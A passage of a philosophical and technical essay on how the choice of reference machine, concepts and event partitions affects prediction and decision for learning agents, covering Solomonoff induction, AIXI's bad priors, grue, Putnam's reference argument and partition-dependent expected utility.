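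Solomonoff's error bound gives the price in terms of predictions. Suppose the bits come from a source μ, which may be random, as long as a program can calculate its probabilities. Let K(μ) be the length of the shortest such program. The agent's prior contains μ with a weight of about 2^(−K(μ)), so M(x) is at least 2^(−K(μ)) · μ(x), and

ln(μ(x)/M(x)) ≤ K(μ) ln 2

for every x, up to a fixed constant. The left side is a sum with one term for each bit. On average, each term equals the relative entropy between the true probabilities for that bit and the agent's, which is at least twice the squared difference between their probabilities for a 1. Adding up over all time, we get

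Σ E[(M(1|past) − μ(1|past))²] ≤ (ln 2 / 2) · K(μ),

again up to a constant, where E is the average over what the source might produce. Since the total is finite, the errors must shrink toward zero. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* calls Solomonoff's estimate the key result that justifies using the method on long sequences of low complexity.

Suppose the agent uses a foreign machine, and translating between the machines takes a program of 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of text. K(μ) can then rise by 1,000, which loosens the bound on total error by (ln 2 / 2) × 1,000, or about 347. Each prediction can add at most 1 to the total. An extra 347 is very little over an endless series of predictions, but an agent that makes only 300 predictions in its life could be confidently wrong every time and stay within it.

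The bound doesn't determine when the errors occur, either. Consider the mixture of green and grue learners, and measure loss as minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability given to what happened. The mixture's total loss can exceed the green learner's by at most 1 bit, because the mixture gives every sequence at least half the probability that the green learner does. But it loses nothing extra before t, and 0.986 of that bit on the first emerald afterward. A bound on lifetime losses is therefore little help to an agent that has staked everything on that emerald.

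Rathmanner and Hutter suggest that an agent with little data put all relevant background knowledge, up to the whole of science if necessary, in front of the string it wants to continue. The combined string is so long that the choice of machine should hardly matter. This helps if the background contains cases on which the vocabularies disagree. For example, someone who has observed many kinds of stones over many dates has evidence against vocabularies that switch all colors at regular intervals. But background knowledge doesn't help with a switch that lies beyond everything known so far.

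The result also depends on whether we fix the machines or the data first. If we fix two machines and then let data from a computable source accumulate, the probabilities they give to all future events converge with probability 1. But if we fix the data first, however much there is, then for any continuation we choose, some machine predicts it. Sterkenburg (2026) writes in *Solomonoff Induction* that for any given sequence the ratio between the probabilities from two machines "can be literally anything". Two such predictors never agree on some sequences, although any computable source has probability 0 of producing one.

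### Approximations that need not agree

No agent can use Solomonoff's prior, M, because no program can calculate it. Some programs run forever without printing anything further, and no general method identifies them all. The usual reply is that M is an ideal that agents can approximate, for instance by stopping every program after a fixed number of steps.

Neth (2022) argues in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that this reply cannot be combined with the reply about the choice of machine. Priors from different machines converge, but nobody can calculate them, and the approximations that agents can calculate need not converge.

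The reason goes back to an argument that Hilary Putnam made against Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic in 1963. For any predictor that a program can calculate, another program can generate a sequence by running the predictor at each step and choosing the bit with the lower predicted probability, or either bit if they are tied. The predictor never gives the correct next bit of this sequence a probability above 1/2. So each computable predictor fails to predict at least one computable sequence, and two predictors may fail on different ones.

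Suppose one predictor treats every bit as a fair coin toss, and another is certain from the start that every bit will be zero. If both see only zeros, the first still gives the next zero a probability of 1/2 after a billion of them, so their predictions never get any closer despite the shared evidence. In less extreme cases, shared evidence can even drive two predictors toward complete disagreement. We could restore convergence by admitting only approximations that treat the same things as impossible, but they would all rule out some computable pattern in advance, which the prior was meant to avoid.

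How much this matters depends on what the agent wants to be protected against. Neth's argument rules out a guarantee that covers all computable patterns at once, but an agent can still hedge between vocabularies that it can list. If it gives equal weight to 1,024 computable learners, each with its own concepts, its total loss will never exceed the best learner's by more than 10 bits, whatever happens. This follows from a general result for mixtures, set out by Sterkenburg, that the extra loss is at most minus the logarithm of the best learner's starting weight. The agent has no protection against a vocabulary that isn't on its list.

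Sterkenburg agrees with Neth's observation and is more skeptical of the whole method. We can describe any computable predictor as an approximation to Solomonoff's if we choose the machine and limits to suit it, so the advice to approximate Solomonoff's predictor excludes none of them. The method's preference for simplicity also doesn't explain its success, because the proof of convergence needs only that the true source has some positive weight, and a prior that favors short programs in a grue-like language meets that condition too. Sterkenburg advises accepting that every usable learner has a bias and thinking hard about which one it should have. This seems right for an agent that revises its concepts. The agent can keep its long-run predictions by giving every rival description some positive weight, but its next prediction depends on how large those weights are.

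### An attempt to remove the machine

Müller tried to remove the dependence on the choice of machine by ranking machines according to how easily other machines can imitate them. The machine with the million coin tosses built in can imitate the ordinary one after reading a single bit, but the ordinary machine needs about a million bits to imitate it. Perhaps unnatural machines are generally hard to imitate.

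To make this precise, Müller sets up a random walk. It starts at any universal machine, which reads a random bit. The machine then waits for the rest of its program, and may now behave like a different computer. The walk continues with more random bits but stays among universal machines. If it spent a stable share of its time at each machine in the long run, we could use these shares as weights to average the machines' priors. Machines that are hard to imitate would have little influence, and nobody would have to choose a vocabulary.

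The shares don't exist, because the walk drifts away instead of settling down. Müller constructs an endless chain of universal machines in which the nth machine leads to the next with probability 1 − 2^(−n). Multiplying these probabilities gives about 0.289, so a walk that enters at the start of the chain has at least that chance of never coming back. The walk does settle down when it is restricted to some sets of machines, but then someone has to choose the set.

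Müller also gives a more general reason for the failure. If we had a good set of machines, we could rearrange their output strings by some fixed computable rule and get another set that works just as well but gives the strings different probabilities. Müller interprets the rearrangement as renaming the objects that the strings describe, and concludes that any attempt to remove the dependence on the choice of machine must leave at least this ambiguity. For example, swapping 0 and 1 in every place after the tth turns a description in terms of green and blue into one in terms of grue and bleen.

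The theorem covers only this random walk. The wider conclusion rests on a symmetry argument, which is convincing for any method that uses only machines and strings, because such a method cannot distinguish a string about colors from its rearrangement. The argument might not apply to a method that also used facts about what the strings describe.

### Agents that avoid the evidence

The error bound offers much less protection when the agent acts instead of only watching, because its actions influence what it observes. The standard model of an acting agent is AIXI, an idealized agent defined by Marcus Hutter. It applies Solomonoff's prior to environments, which are programs that respond to its actions with observations and rewards between 0 and 1. It then chooses the actions with the highest expected reward, giving later rewards less weight. AIXI learns to predict the results of actions it takes,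 but not necessarily of actions it never tries.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that a bad reference machine can exploit this gap. Choose any computable policy, such as "do nothing". Let ξ be the mixture of environments from an ordinary machine. Now define an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows the policy, and that gives a reward of 0 forever once the agent departs from it. Leike and Hutter call this punishment "hell". For a small number ε, they build a new prior,

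ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ,

which is still universal, because it gives every environment in the original mixture some weight.

If ε = 0.01, the normalized weights are 1/1.01, or about 0.99, for ν and about 0.0099 for ξ. While the agent follows the policy, ν and ξ assign the same probability to everything it sees, so the weights do not change. The agent therefore continues to believe, with about 99 per cent probability, that any departure leads to hell. Even if, under ξ, departing gave the maximum reward of 1, its expected value would be only about 0.0099. The agent therefore follows the policy as long as it expects a value above 0.01 from doing so. This case has the same structure as the emerald mixture, except that the agent's departure from the policy takes the place of time t, and the agent has reason never to depart.

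A short translation between machines can still have a large effect on an agent's behavior. The new machine needs fewer than ten extra bits to imitate the ordinary one, since ξ keeps a weight of 0.005. Ten bits loosen an observer's bound on squared errors by less than 3.5, but they can permanently determine how an agent acts. In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, the agent receives a reward of 1 for every bit it predicts correctly. The bad prior makes AIXI follow a policy that gets only every third bit right, which is worse than guessing at random. AIXI abandons this policy if it cares only about the next reward, because a threat about later rewards then doesn't affect its choice.

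A second construction scrambles the agent's actions. Suppose the agent has two actions, 0 and 1, and cares only about the next m steps. The machine reads the first m bits of each program as a code and flips the agent's action at every step where the code has a 1. The prior gives all codes the same weight, so whatever the agent does, the environment is equally likely to receive any sequence of actions. All policies then have the same expected reward, and AIXI's behavior depends only on how it breaks ties. Leike and Hutter consider this machine unnatural, since it has no programs of m bits or fewer, and the construction fails if the agent's lifetime increases while the machine stays the same.

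One could try to exclude such machines by requiring short translators to and from some ordinary machine. As Leike and Hutter point out, someone then has to choose the ordinary machine. The requirement also seems too weak to exclude the threat of hell, because one of the translators has to describe the policy and ε, and a policy such as "do nothing" has a very short description.

Later work has not removed the problem. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proves a version for classes of environments that do not contain the mixture ξ. It pairs each environment with a copy that punishes departures from the policy, and gives the copy much more weight. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still lists bad priors as a reason why AIXI may never come to act optimally, and names added exploration as a way to alleviate this. One method is Thompson sampling. The agent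 picks an environment at random according to its current probabilities, then acts for a while as if it were the real one. With the weights above, about one pick in a hundred would come from ξ. The agent would then sometimes depart from the policy, and one departure is enough to test the threat.

Leike and Hutter discuss an agent called BayesExp, whose average performance approaches the best possible in every computable environment, whatever the machine. To achieve this, it has to explore by taking actions that it considers very likely to be harmful or dangerous. It can also meet this standard by entering a trap, where even the best possible performance is poor. The risk is smaller in environments where the agent can recover from every mistake. If such an environment has a finite number of states, an agent that looks further and further ahead comes to act optimally without any added exploration.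 Where some mistakes are permanent, an agent whose concepts make an untried action look fatal can find out whether it is fatal only by trying it, and sometimes it will be.

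## Whether some concepts are better founded than others

A reason to prefer "green" to "grue" would help an agent that has to weight vocabularies before it sees any evidence. Philosophers have looked for one in how people have used a concept, in how much the things it covers resemble each other, and in the structure of the world. Each proposal requires the agent to know something that a bare list of states doesn't contain.

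### Past use

To *project* a predicate is to extend it from examined cases to unexamined ones, as we do when we predict that the next emerald will be green. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014), the grue example shows that we can't learn by induction without distinguishing predicates we can project from those we can't. Goodman based the distinction on *entrenchment*, which a predicate gains as people project it. If two hypotheses fit all the evidence but conflict about new cases, we should drop the one whose predicate is much less entrenched. Renaming a predicate doesn't change its entrenchment, because entrenchment belongs to the class of things the word covers.

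To use this rule, an agent needs a record of past predictions and the concept behind each. It could also use the record to set a prior. Suppose the record leads it to favor the green learner of the previous section over the grue learner by 999 to 1. After seeing 100 green emeralds, it assigns a probability of about 0.989 to the first emerald after t being green, while an agent that weights the two learners equally assigns 0.5.

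A new agent has no record, and the record of a community that had always projected "grue" would support predicting blue emeralds. An agent also can't count past uses of a concept unless it already knows which concept people were using. Lewis (1983), in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, discusses a puzzle of Saul Kripke's in which "quaddition" is the same as addition for small numbers but gives 5 if either number exceeds some bound. The record of someone who has only worked with numbers below the bound fits both operations. In the same way, everything that people called "green" before t was also grue. Dorst (2014), in *Entrenchment and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, connects this puzzle with Goodman's proposal.

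### Regions in a quality space

The cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors proposed a test for natural properties that an agent can compute. Each object is represented as a point in a space whose dimensions are the ways objects can differ, such as hue or weight, and similar objects lie close together. A property is natural only if it fills a *convex* region, one that contains every point on the straight line between any two of its points.

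Suppose stones with a hue below 1 are green and those above 1 are blue, and add the time of first examination as a second dimension. A stone of hue 0.2 first examined a year before t is grue, and so is a stone of hue 1.2 first examined three years after t. A stone of hue 0.7 first examined a year after t lies halfway between them, but it is green, so it isn't grue. Grue therefore fails the test, while green passes because any stone between two green stones also has a hue below 1.

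But another agent could replace hue with "grhue", which equals hue for stones examined before t and 2 minus hue for all others. Grue stones are then those with a grhue below 1, which is a convex region, and green fails the convexity test by the same calculation. The agent therefore needs the right dimensions before it can apply the test.

Psychologists find such dimensions by asking people how similar things look, then placing the things so that the distances between them match the answers. These answers favor hue, but nobody can have compared stones before t that were first found after t. Mormann (1993) argues that convexity often fails to separate natural predicates from grue-like ones, and connects this problem with an old dispute about how far the geometry of space is a matter of convention.

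Others, including Hernández-Conde in *A case against convexity in conceptual spaces*, doubt that human concepts are convex. If a concept consists of a typical example and whatever is similar enough to it, the concept's region should contain the line from the example to each member, but it need not contain the line between two other members. Gärdenfors defends convexity as an empirical hypothesis about the concepts people use. Even if it is a good hypothesis about people, it could be a poor guide for an agent that predicts things people never had to tell apart.

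### Natural properties and structure

David Lewis based the ranking on objective differences between properties. He counts any class of things as a property, so any two things share infinitely many properties. A small minority of properties are *natural*. Things that share them resemble each other, and they are the properties that matter to what things can cause. In *Putnam's Paradox* (1984), Lewis suggests that the most natural properties are the fundamental properties of physics, such as mass and charge. Other properties are less natural the longer the chain of definitions that connects them to the fundamental ones. For example, silver things form a more natural class than metal things, followed by green things and then grue things.

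A machine whose built-in operations correspond to the fundamental properties could be the reference machine that Müller could not find. If the agent used this machine, and "grue" took 20 more bits to define on it than "green", hypotheses about grue would start with about a millionth of the weight of the matching hypotheses about green.

However, someone would have to give the agent the list of fundamental properties. Sider, in *Writing the Book of the World*, would make that list longer by adding logical concepts such as "there is". On his view, the world has a structure that a good description has to match, so a true theory in the wrong concepts still falls short. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews discussion of the book, Sider doesn't define structure in other terms and thinks we grasp the notion through its role in reasoning. To decide what is structural, he looks to the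 concepts our best theories need. Dorr's *Reading 'Writing the Book of the World'* (2013) raises puzzles about this method. An agent that followed it would reason in a circle, since which theory looks simplest depends partly on the vocabulary in which the agent measures simplicity.

Critics also deny that some concepts are objectively better founded than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties* describes the view that any such ranking reflects human purposes rather than a feature of the world. Shamik Dasgupta grants that natural properties exist but questions why anyone should value them. As Sider (2022) explains the objection in *Dasgupta's Detonation*, there are also "shmatural" properties, related to the natural ones as grue is to green, and people who theorized in shmatural terms could claim "shmvalue" for their theories just as we claim value for ours. Sider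 replies that this parallel standard doesn't make ours less objective, provided we understand objectivity properly.

If what things cause depends on their natural properties, as Lewis holds, then an agent should predict better by using concepts that pick out those properties. But the agent has to assume that the world's regularities follow natural properties in unexamined cases before the evidence can support that assumption.

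### What the words refer to

Hilary Putnam's argument concerns what an agent's words refer to. *Putnam's model theoretic argument* (Iseda, 1997) illustrates it with three words and five objects, but two objects are enough, so we use the lamp and the door from our room. The lamp is metal and on, and the door is wooden and open. We now swap the two objects everywhere in the agent's language.

| Word | Covers before the swap | Covers after the swap |
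|---|---|---|
| "Lamp" | the lamp | the door |
| "Door" | the door | the lamp |
| "burns" | the lamp only | the door only |
| "is wooden" | the door only | the lamp only |

"Lamp burns" was true because "burns" covered the lamp. It is still true because "Lamp" now refers to the door and "burns" covers the door. "Door burns" is false under both readings, "something is wooden" is true under both, and every other sentence in these words also keeps its truth value. In general, an object x belongs to a class S exactly when the object swapped for x belongs to the class swapped for S. You therefore can't work out which reading is right from a list of the true sentences.

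Suppose the agent stores its goal as "Lamp burns". Under the swapped reading, the goal is about the door. The table covers only one state of the room, so we still have to decide what "burns" applies to in the others. One option is to let it mean "is open", which makes the agent's goal an open door. The two readings agree when the lamp is on and the door is open, or when the lamp is off and the door is closed, and disagree in the other two states.

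An agent that could check the sentence in all four states could rule out that reading, but not one in which "lamp" refers to the door and "burns" applies to the door in exactly those states in which the lamp is on. "Lamp burns" still picks out the same event under this reading. This is harmless if the agent assigns value to the event, but it can do harm if the agent also uses "lamp" by itself, for example to decide which object to carry to safety in a fire.

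Lewis shows that the problem also arises for beliefs and desires. An agent might press a switch connected to a lamp in a sealed vault, where the agent will never see it. The agent might value a lit lamp at 1 and a dark one at 0, and believe that the lamp will be lit with probability 0.9 if it presses the switch and 0.1 if it doesn't. Or it might value a dark lamp at 1 and a lit one at 0, and assign the same probabilities to the lamp being dark. In both cases, the expected utility is 0.9 for pressing and 0.1 for not pressing, so the agent behaves the same way.

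Lewis calls two possible worlds equivalent if the agent's evidence and behavior are the same in both. If we swap the probabilities and values of two equivalent worlds, the agent's actions still make just as much sense. So the outcome that the agent wants can change to its opposite while expected utilities stay the same.

One causal reply is that "lamp" refers to the lamp because the lamp causes the agent to use the word, for instance by shining on a sensor. Lewis prefers a reply he takes from G. H. Merrill, that natural classes make better referents. "Things that are burning" is a fairly natural class, unlike "doors in those states in which a lamp is on". On this view, the correct interpretation best balances making the agent's theory true with giving its words natural referents.

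Naturalness alone can't decide the vault case, because dark is no less natural than lit. Lewis also relies on a principle of charity, by which we should attribute to an agent the beliefs that would be reasonable for someone with its history. If every switch the agent has pressed turned a lamp on, expecting this one to produce darkness would be as odd as expecting blue emeralds. Naturalness matters here because it makes the ordinary way of learning from past switches count as the reasonable one.

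Putnam answered such replies by calling them "just more theory". If we add "a word refers to what causes its use" to the agent's sentences, we can reinterpret "causes" along with everything else, and the new sentence will also be true under the swap. Lewis responds that this misunderstands the proposal, which requires the word to be causally connected to the lamp and not just that a sentence about causes be true. According to PhilPapers' *The Model Theoretic Argument*, much of the later literature is about whether Putnam's answer is acceptable.

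Lewis seems right about this. A wire from the sensor connects the lamp to the agent's word regardless of what the agent's sentences about wires mean. But an agent that revises its goal by consulting only its own sentences doesn't use that wire, and nothing in the vault is wired to a sensor.

### When a prediction is nearly right

Even when nobody disputes what a word refers to, the choice of basic concepts affects which false predictions count as close to the truth, as in Miller's weather example. In the table, theory A is the forecast that was wrong only about the heat, and theory B is the one that was wrong about everything.

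| | Hot | Rainy | Windy | Minnesotan (hot if and only if rainy) | Arizonan (hot if and only if windy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Theory A | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| Theory B | no | no | no | yes | yes |

B does better than A in terms of hot, minnesotan and arizonan because Miller's new words stand for relations between the ordinary concepts. B gets those relations right, although it gets all the ordinary concepts wrong.

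Measured quantities have the same problem. Let x be the temperature indoors and y the temperature outdoors, and suppose someone else uses u = 3x − 2y and v = 4x − 3y. The reverse definitions have the same form: x = 3u − 2v and y = 4u − 3v. If the true temperatures are 20 and 10 degrees, then u is 40 and v is 50. A forecast of 21 and 9 is off by one degree on each temperature, while a forecast of 22 and 13 is off by two and three degrees. In terms of u and v, the first forecast becomes 45 and 57, which is off by 5 and 7. The second becomes 40 and 49, which is exactly right about u and off by 1 on v.

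So "nearly right" has no fixed meaning until someone says how to measure distance. Raclavský accepts this in *Conceptual Dependence of Verisimilitude*, holding that a theory is close to the truth relative to a system of concepts, and rejects Miller's demand that the ranking survive translation. This view is consistent, but it doesn't tell the agent which system to use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats translation as a serious problem for measures based on likeness. Karl Popper's earlier definition of closeness compares the true and false consequences of theories, so it doesn't depend on the choice of basic concepts. But it can't rank A above B, or any false theory above another.

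One way for an agent to avoid the problem is to forecast in probabilities and score each forecast by the probability it gave to the state that occurred. If the agent gave hot, rainy and windy weather a probability of 0.3, that same state also has a probability of 0.3 under Miller's description, so any score based on that number is unchanged.

An agent can also ask how much it would lose by acting on a false forecast. A sailor who stays in port when it is windy does better with theory A. A farmer whose crop rots in cold rain and withers in hot, dry weather needs to know only whether the weather will be minnesotan, which B predicts correctly and A does not. The loss depends on which events matter to the agent, not on how it describes them. But different events matter to different agents, so no single ranking of A and B by closeness to the truth serves both the sailor and the farmer.

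### Different theories, same observations

W. V. Quine claimed that different theories can fit all possible observations equally well, so an agent's observations need not rule out all but one theory. He discussed an example from Henri Poincaré. In one theory, space is infinite and objects keep their size as they move. In the other, space is a finite ball in which everything, including rulers and travelers, shrinks as it approaches the edge, so nobody ever gets there. If the shrinking follows the right law, no measurement can distinguish the two theories.

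In this case we can turn one theory into the other by reinterpreting words such as "length". Quine made the more ambitious claim that our theory of the world must have rivals that fit every possible observation but can't be reconciled with it by any such reinterpretation. He returned to the subject in *Pursuit of Truth*, under the headings "Equivalent theories" and "Irresoluble rivalry".

An agent that values only observable outcomes can use any of these theories, since they all predict the same observations. If it cares about something unobservable, such as whether space goes on forever, it needs to know whether a translation between the theories exists and what that outcome becomes under it. Without a translation, the agent can't infer what its goal becomes in the rival theory just from the theories' complete agreement about observations.

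Logicians call two theories *definitionally equivalent* if they differ only in vocabulary, in the sense that adding definitions of each one's concepts to the other produces two enlarged theories with exactly the same consequences. A theory of the weather in Miller's words is definitionally equivalent to its ordinary counterpart. If we add definitions of "rainy" and "windy" to the first and of "minnesotan" and "arizonan" to the second, both have the same five concepts and the same consequences. Barrett and Halvorson, in *Glymour and Quine on Theoretical Equivalence*, compare a formal criterion from Clark Glymour with one that Quine proposed in 1975, and find Quine's unsatisfactory because it counts too many theories as equivalent.

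An endless row of lamps, numbered from 0, shows how a looser test can go wrong. An unrestricted theory allows any combination of lamps to be on, while a restricted theory adds that if lamp 0 is on, all of them are. We can translate the unrestricted theory into the restricted one by adding 1 to each lamp's number, because the lamps after lamp 0 can be on in any combination when lamp 0 is off. In the opposite direction, we leave "lamp 0 is on" unchanged and translate "lamp 5 is on" as "lamp 0 or lamp 5 is on", and likewise for every other lamp. Both translations are faithful in Halpern and Koller's sense. Yet no set of definitions can make the two theories the same, because "lamp 0 is on" settles the state of every lamp in the restricted theory, and no finite sentence does so in the unrestricted one. To be sure of getting its old world-model back, an agent therefore has to check that translating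 each concept there and back returns the original concept.

The test also can't distinguish theories by subject matter. Suppose one theory's only concept is "lamp on" and another's is "door open". Both theories just allow two states, so they pass the test if we define each concept as the other. To exclude such matches, we have to hold something fixed from outside the theories, such as what the agent observes when the lamp is on.

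### Restrictions and priors

Halpern and Koller let the designer choose which translations should leave an agent's predictions unchanged. Their three-color argument depends on translating "colorful" as "red", and the proposals differ in whether they give the agent a reason to reject that translation.

A causal account of reference restricts how an agent's concepts can be translated. If blue things also lead the agent to use the word "colorful", then translating that word as "red" is a mistake. The account doesn't supply a prior, and it works only for concepts that are in causal contact with what they describe.

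Convexity also restricts translations, but only after someone has chosen the geometry. If the hues lie around a circle with gray at the center, the straight line from red to the opposite green passes through gray. "Colorful" is therefore not a convex region, and even the harmless translation "red or blue or green" fails the test. If hue and vividness are separate axes instead, "colorful" covers everything above a certain vividness and passes. The harmful translation then fails, because under it "colorless" has to become "blue, green or colorless", which is not convex. Neither geometry determines how probable any region is.

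Entrenchment supplies a prior, at least for concepts with a history of use. Naturalness and structure could supply a prior based on the length of definitions, and could also restrict translations to those that match natural concepts with natural ones. To use either of these, the agent needs the list of which concepts are natural. Without it, naturalness may still make it true that the agent's goal is about the lamp, but the agent can't use naturalness to predict anything.

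Definitional equivalence rules out few redefinitions, since it allows any in which the old and new concepts can be defined in terms of each other. For example, it allows an agent to replace green and blue with grue and bleen, and it provides no prior that would favor starting with one pair over the other.

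## Expected utility when events are divided differently

To choose an act, an agent combines its probabilities with its values, usually one cell of a partition at a time. A farmer might divide the possible summers into wet and dry, or divide the dry ones further into mild and hot. The finer division need not change the farmer's probability for a dry summer, but it may change what the farmer does, depending on the formula for the value of an act.

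### Jeffrey's formula

In *The Logic of Decision* (1965), the philosopher Richard Jeffrey assigns values to events and treats an act as an event that the agent can make true. The value of an act A is

V(A) = Σ P(S|A) · V(S and A),

where the sum runs over the cells S of a partition. P(S|A) is the probability of a cell given that the agent does A, and V(S and A) is the value of doing A when S is the case.

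Every partition gives the same answer. To see why, suppose we split a cell S into two parts, T and U. The formula also applies to the event "S and A", whose value is the average over its parts:

V(S and A) = P(T|S and A) · V(T and A) + P(U|S and A) · V(U and A).

We now multiply both sides by P(S|A). Since P(S|A) · P(T|S and A) equals P(T|A), and likewise for U, we get

P(S|A) · V(S and A) = P(T|A) · V(T and A) + P(U|A) · V(U and A).

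The left side is what S contributed to V(A) before the split, and the right side is what its parts contribute afterward. Two partitions that cut across each other also give the same V(A), because each gives the same value as the partition formed by their overlaps.

For example, an act has a value of 10 with probability 0.2 and 5 with probability 0.8. Looking more closely, the agent sees that the 5 is the weighted average of two cases, one worth 2 with probability 0.2 and one worth 6 with probability 0.6. The last column is for an agent that ignores the probabilities and weights all cells equally.

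| Cells | Weighted by probability | Weighted equally |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 5 | 2 + 4 = 6 | 7.5 |
| 10, 2 and 6 | 2 + 0.4 + 3.6 = 6 | 6 |

If the alternative is a sure 7, Jeffrey's agent takes it under both descriptions. The agent with equal weights prefers the gamble under the first description and the sure 7 under the second. The equal-weights agent would reverse its choice even if we split the 5 into two cells worth 5 each, since the average of 10, 5 and 5 is about 6.7, which is below 7.

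An agent can use its probabilities and still fail the test. In Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility, an agent may give bad outcomes extra weight. It starts from the worst value and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a function of the probability of doing at least that well. If the function is the square, the three-cell gamble is worth

2 + 0.8² × 4 + 0.2² × 4 = 4.72.

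If the agent first evaluates the cases worth 2 and 6 together, their combined value is 2 + 0.75² × 4 = 4.25, and the value of the whole gamble is 4.25 + 0.2² × 5.75 = 4.48. The agent would therefore choose a sure 4.6 over the gamble under this division, but take the gamble under the other. It could always use the finest division, but then hardly any option is safe, because even a guaranteed million is a gamble on how the money will affect its owner's life.

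### When probabilities depend on the list

Ahn and Ergin (2010), in *Framing Contingencies*, developed a formal theory of agents whose probabilities depend on how someone lists the possibilities. The agent has a weight ν(E) for every event E. Faced with a list of events E₁ to Eₙ, it gives each one the probability

P(Eᵢ) = ν(Eᵢ) / Σ ν(Eⱼ)

and then maximizes expected utility as usual. If the weight of every event is the sum of the weights of its parts, the list makes no difference. If all events have the same weight, we get the agent that weights cells equally.

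Their main example is health insurance. One policy lists "surgery", and another lists "laminotomy" (an operation on the spine) and "other surgeries" with the same coverage for both. A consumer may pay more for the second policy because it brings an overlooked operation to mind. Suppose surgery has a weight of 1 and no surgery a weight of 4, so the probability of surgery is 0.2. If laminotomy has a weight of 0.5 and other surgeries 0.9, the longer list raises this probability to 1.4/5.4, or about 0.26. A policy that pays $10,000 for any operation then seems worth about $2,590 instead of $2,000.

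Ahn and Ergin assume that a consumer comparing two policies keeps in mind every event on either policy's list, along with the overlaps between events. One insurer's brochure can therefore change what the consumer will pay for a rival's policy. The effect may be permanent, since seeing a shorter list later won't make the consumer forget a possibility.

In 1978, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested how people respond to such lists. They asked volunteers how often various causes would explain a car's failure to start. One group saw six named causes and "all other problems", and gave this last category an average probability of about 0.08. Another group saw the list without the starting system, the ignition system and vandalism. The first group had given those three causes a total of 0.39, so the second group should have given "all other problems" about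 0.47. It gave only 0.14. Car mechanics' estimates also depended on which parts the list mentioned.

Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, suggest that people start by giving every listed event the same probability and then adjust too little for what they know. They asked business students at Duke University about the salaries of recent graduates. Ahn and Ergin report that the students' estimates for Harvard law graduates depended heavily on how finely the questions divided the salary ranges, and their estimates for Duke business graduates much less so. Knowing the subject seems to reduce the effect but not remove it.

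*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* models a judged probability as a mixture of the support for an event and an equal share for each event on the list. If an agent weights the two components equally, its value for the gamble above falls from 6.75 with two cells to 6 with three. This agent would still reverse its choice if the alternative were a sure 6.5, but not if it were a sure 7.

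Money and competition don't eliminate the effect. Sonnemann, Camerer and colleagues found it in markets where informed traders bet on the basketball playoffs and the soccer World Cup (*Partition-Dependent Framing Effects in Lab and Field Prediction Markets*). Forgotten possibilities can't fully explain it either. In an experiment by Fox and Rottenstreich, people judged how likely Sunday was to be the hottest day of the coming week. Their answers depended on whether the wording led them to think of the other six days separately or as a group, even though nobody had forgotten those days. A replication, *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, supports the effect but describes it as "more nuanced and context-dependent than expected".

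### Small worlds

No agent can list every detail that might matter, so all agents work with coarse descriptions. The statistician Leonard Savage called such a description a *small world* in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). One of his examples is a man choosing between a sedan, a convertible and no car. Owning the convertible is a single outcome in this small world, but in a more detailed description it is a gamble on repairs, accidents and the weather. According to *Making decisions in large worlds*, Savage considered his theory valid only in a small world, where an agent can always consider the possibilities before it acts, and not in a large world, where it cannot assess some of them until they arise.

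A coarse description gives the right expected utility under two conditions. The probability of each coarse event has to be the sum of the probabilities of its parts, and the utility of each coarse outcome has to be the average utility of what it might lead to, weighted by probability. In Savage's theory the second condition is hard to meet, because an outcome must have the same utility in every state.

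Suppose the possible prizes are an umbrella and nothing. An umbrella is worth 3 to the agent if it rains tomorrow and 1 if it stays dry, and the agent thinks these are equally likely. A ticket for an umbrella if it rains is therefore worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, and a ticket for an umbrella if it stays dry is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Savage's method treats an umbrella as equally valuable in either case, so it attributes the agent's preference for the first ticket to probabilities of 0.75 for rain and 0.25 for dry weather. The agent's other choices fit these probabilities too. For example, the agent values a ticket with a 75 per cent chance of an umbrella in any weather at 0.75 × 2 = 1.5, the same as the rain ticket.

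The mistake does no harm as long as the prizes are umbrellas. But if the agent uses 0.75 to price a ticket that pays 1 in money when it rains, it will pay up to 0.75 for something worth 0.5. Savage constructed a mathematical example with this structure, which he called a *pseudo-microcosm*. It is a small world that satisfies all his axioms but gives different probabilities from the larger world that contains it. Adding other prizes can expose the error. If sunglasses are worth 1 in rain and 3 in dry weather, choices about sunglasses imply a probability of 0.25 for rain, which contradicts the choices about umbrellas.

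Jeffrey's formula avoids this problem by giving "umbrella and rain" and "umbrella and dry" separate values. *Subjective naturalism in decision theory* names another advantage of Jeffrey's approach, which is that agents don't have to rank acts that are clearly impossible. Savage's agents do, because he combines every state with every outcome. They must rank even an act that would get them home dry after walking through pouring rain without an umbrella. However, agents' preferences reveal less about them in Jeffrey's approach, because those preferences usually don't determine a unique set of probabilities.

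To calculate the value of a coarse outcome, the agent still needs to know what the outcome might lead to. *Bounded rationality and small worlds* (Grant and Quiggin, 2008) studies when a limited description is good enough for a particular decision by an agent whose awareness increases over time. An agent can check a coarse description against a finer one that it already has, but not against details that have never occurred to it.

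### Partitions in causal decision theory

The probabilities in Jeffrey's formula treat an act as evidence. Suppose half of a population has a hidden illness with a value of −10. The illness makes people crave a certain tea, which is pleasant (worth 1) and has no effect on health. If 80 per cent of those who drink the tea are ill, and 20 per cent of those who don't, then the formula gives

V(tea) = 1 − 0.8 × 10 = −7 and V(no tea) = −0.2 × 10 = −2.

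An agent using the formula would refuse the tea, although refusing can't make it any healthier. Some defenders of the formula reply that an agent that notices its own craving already has the bad news about its health, so it learns nothing more by drinking the tea.

*Causal decision theory* instead evaluates an act by what it would bring about. In David Lewis's version, the agent divides the possibilities into *dependency hypotheses*, K, each of which specifies how outcomes depend on the agent's acts. The value of an act is then

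U(A) = Σ P(K) · V(K and A).

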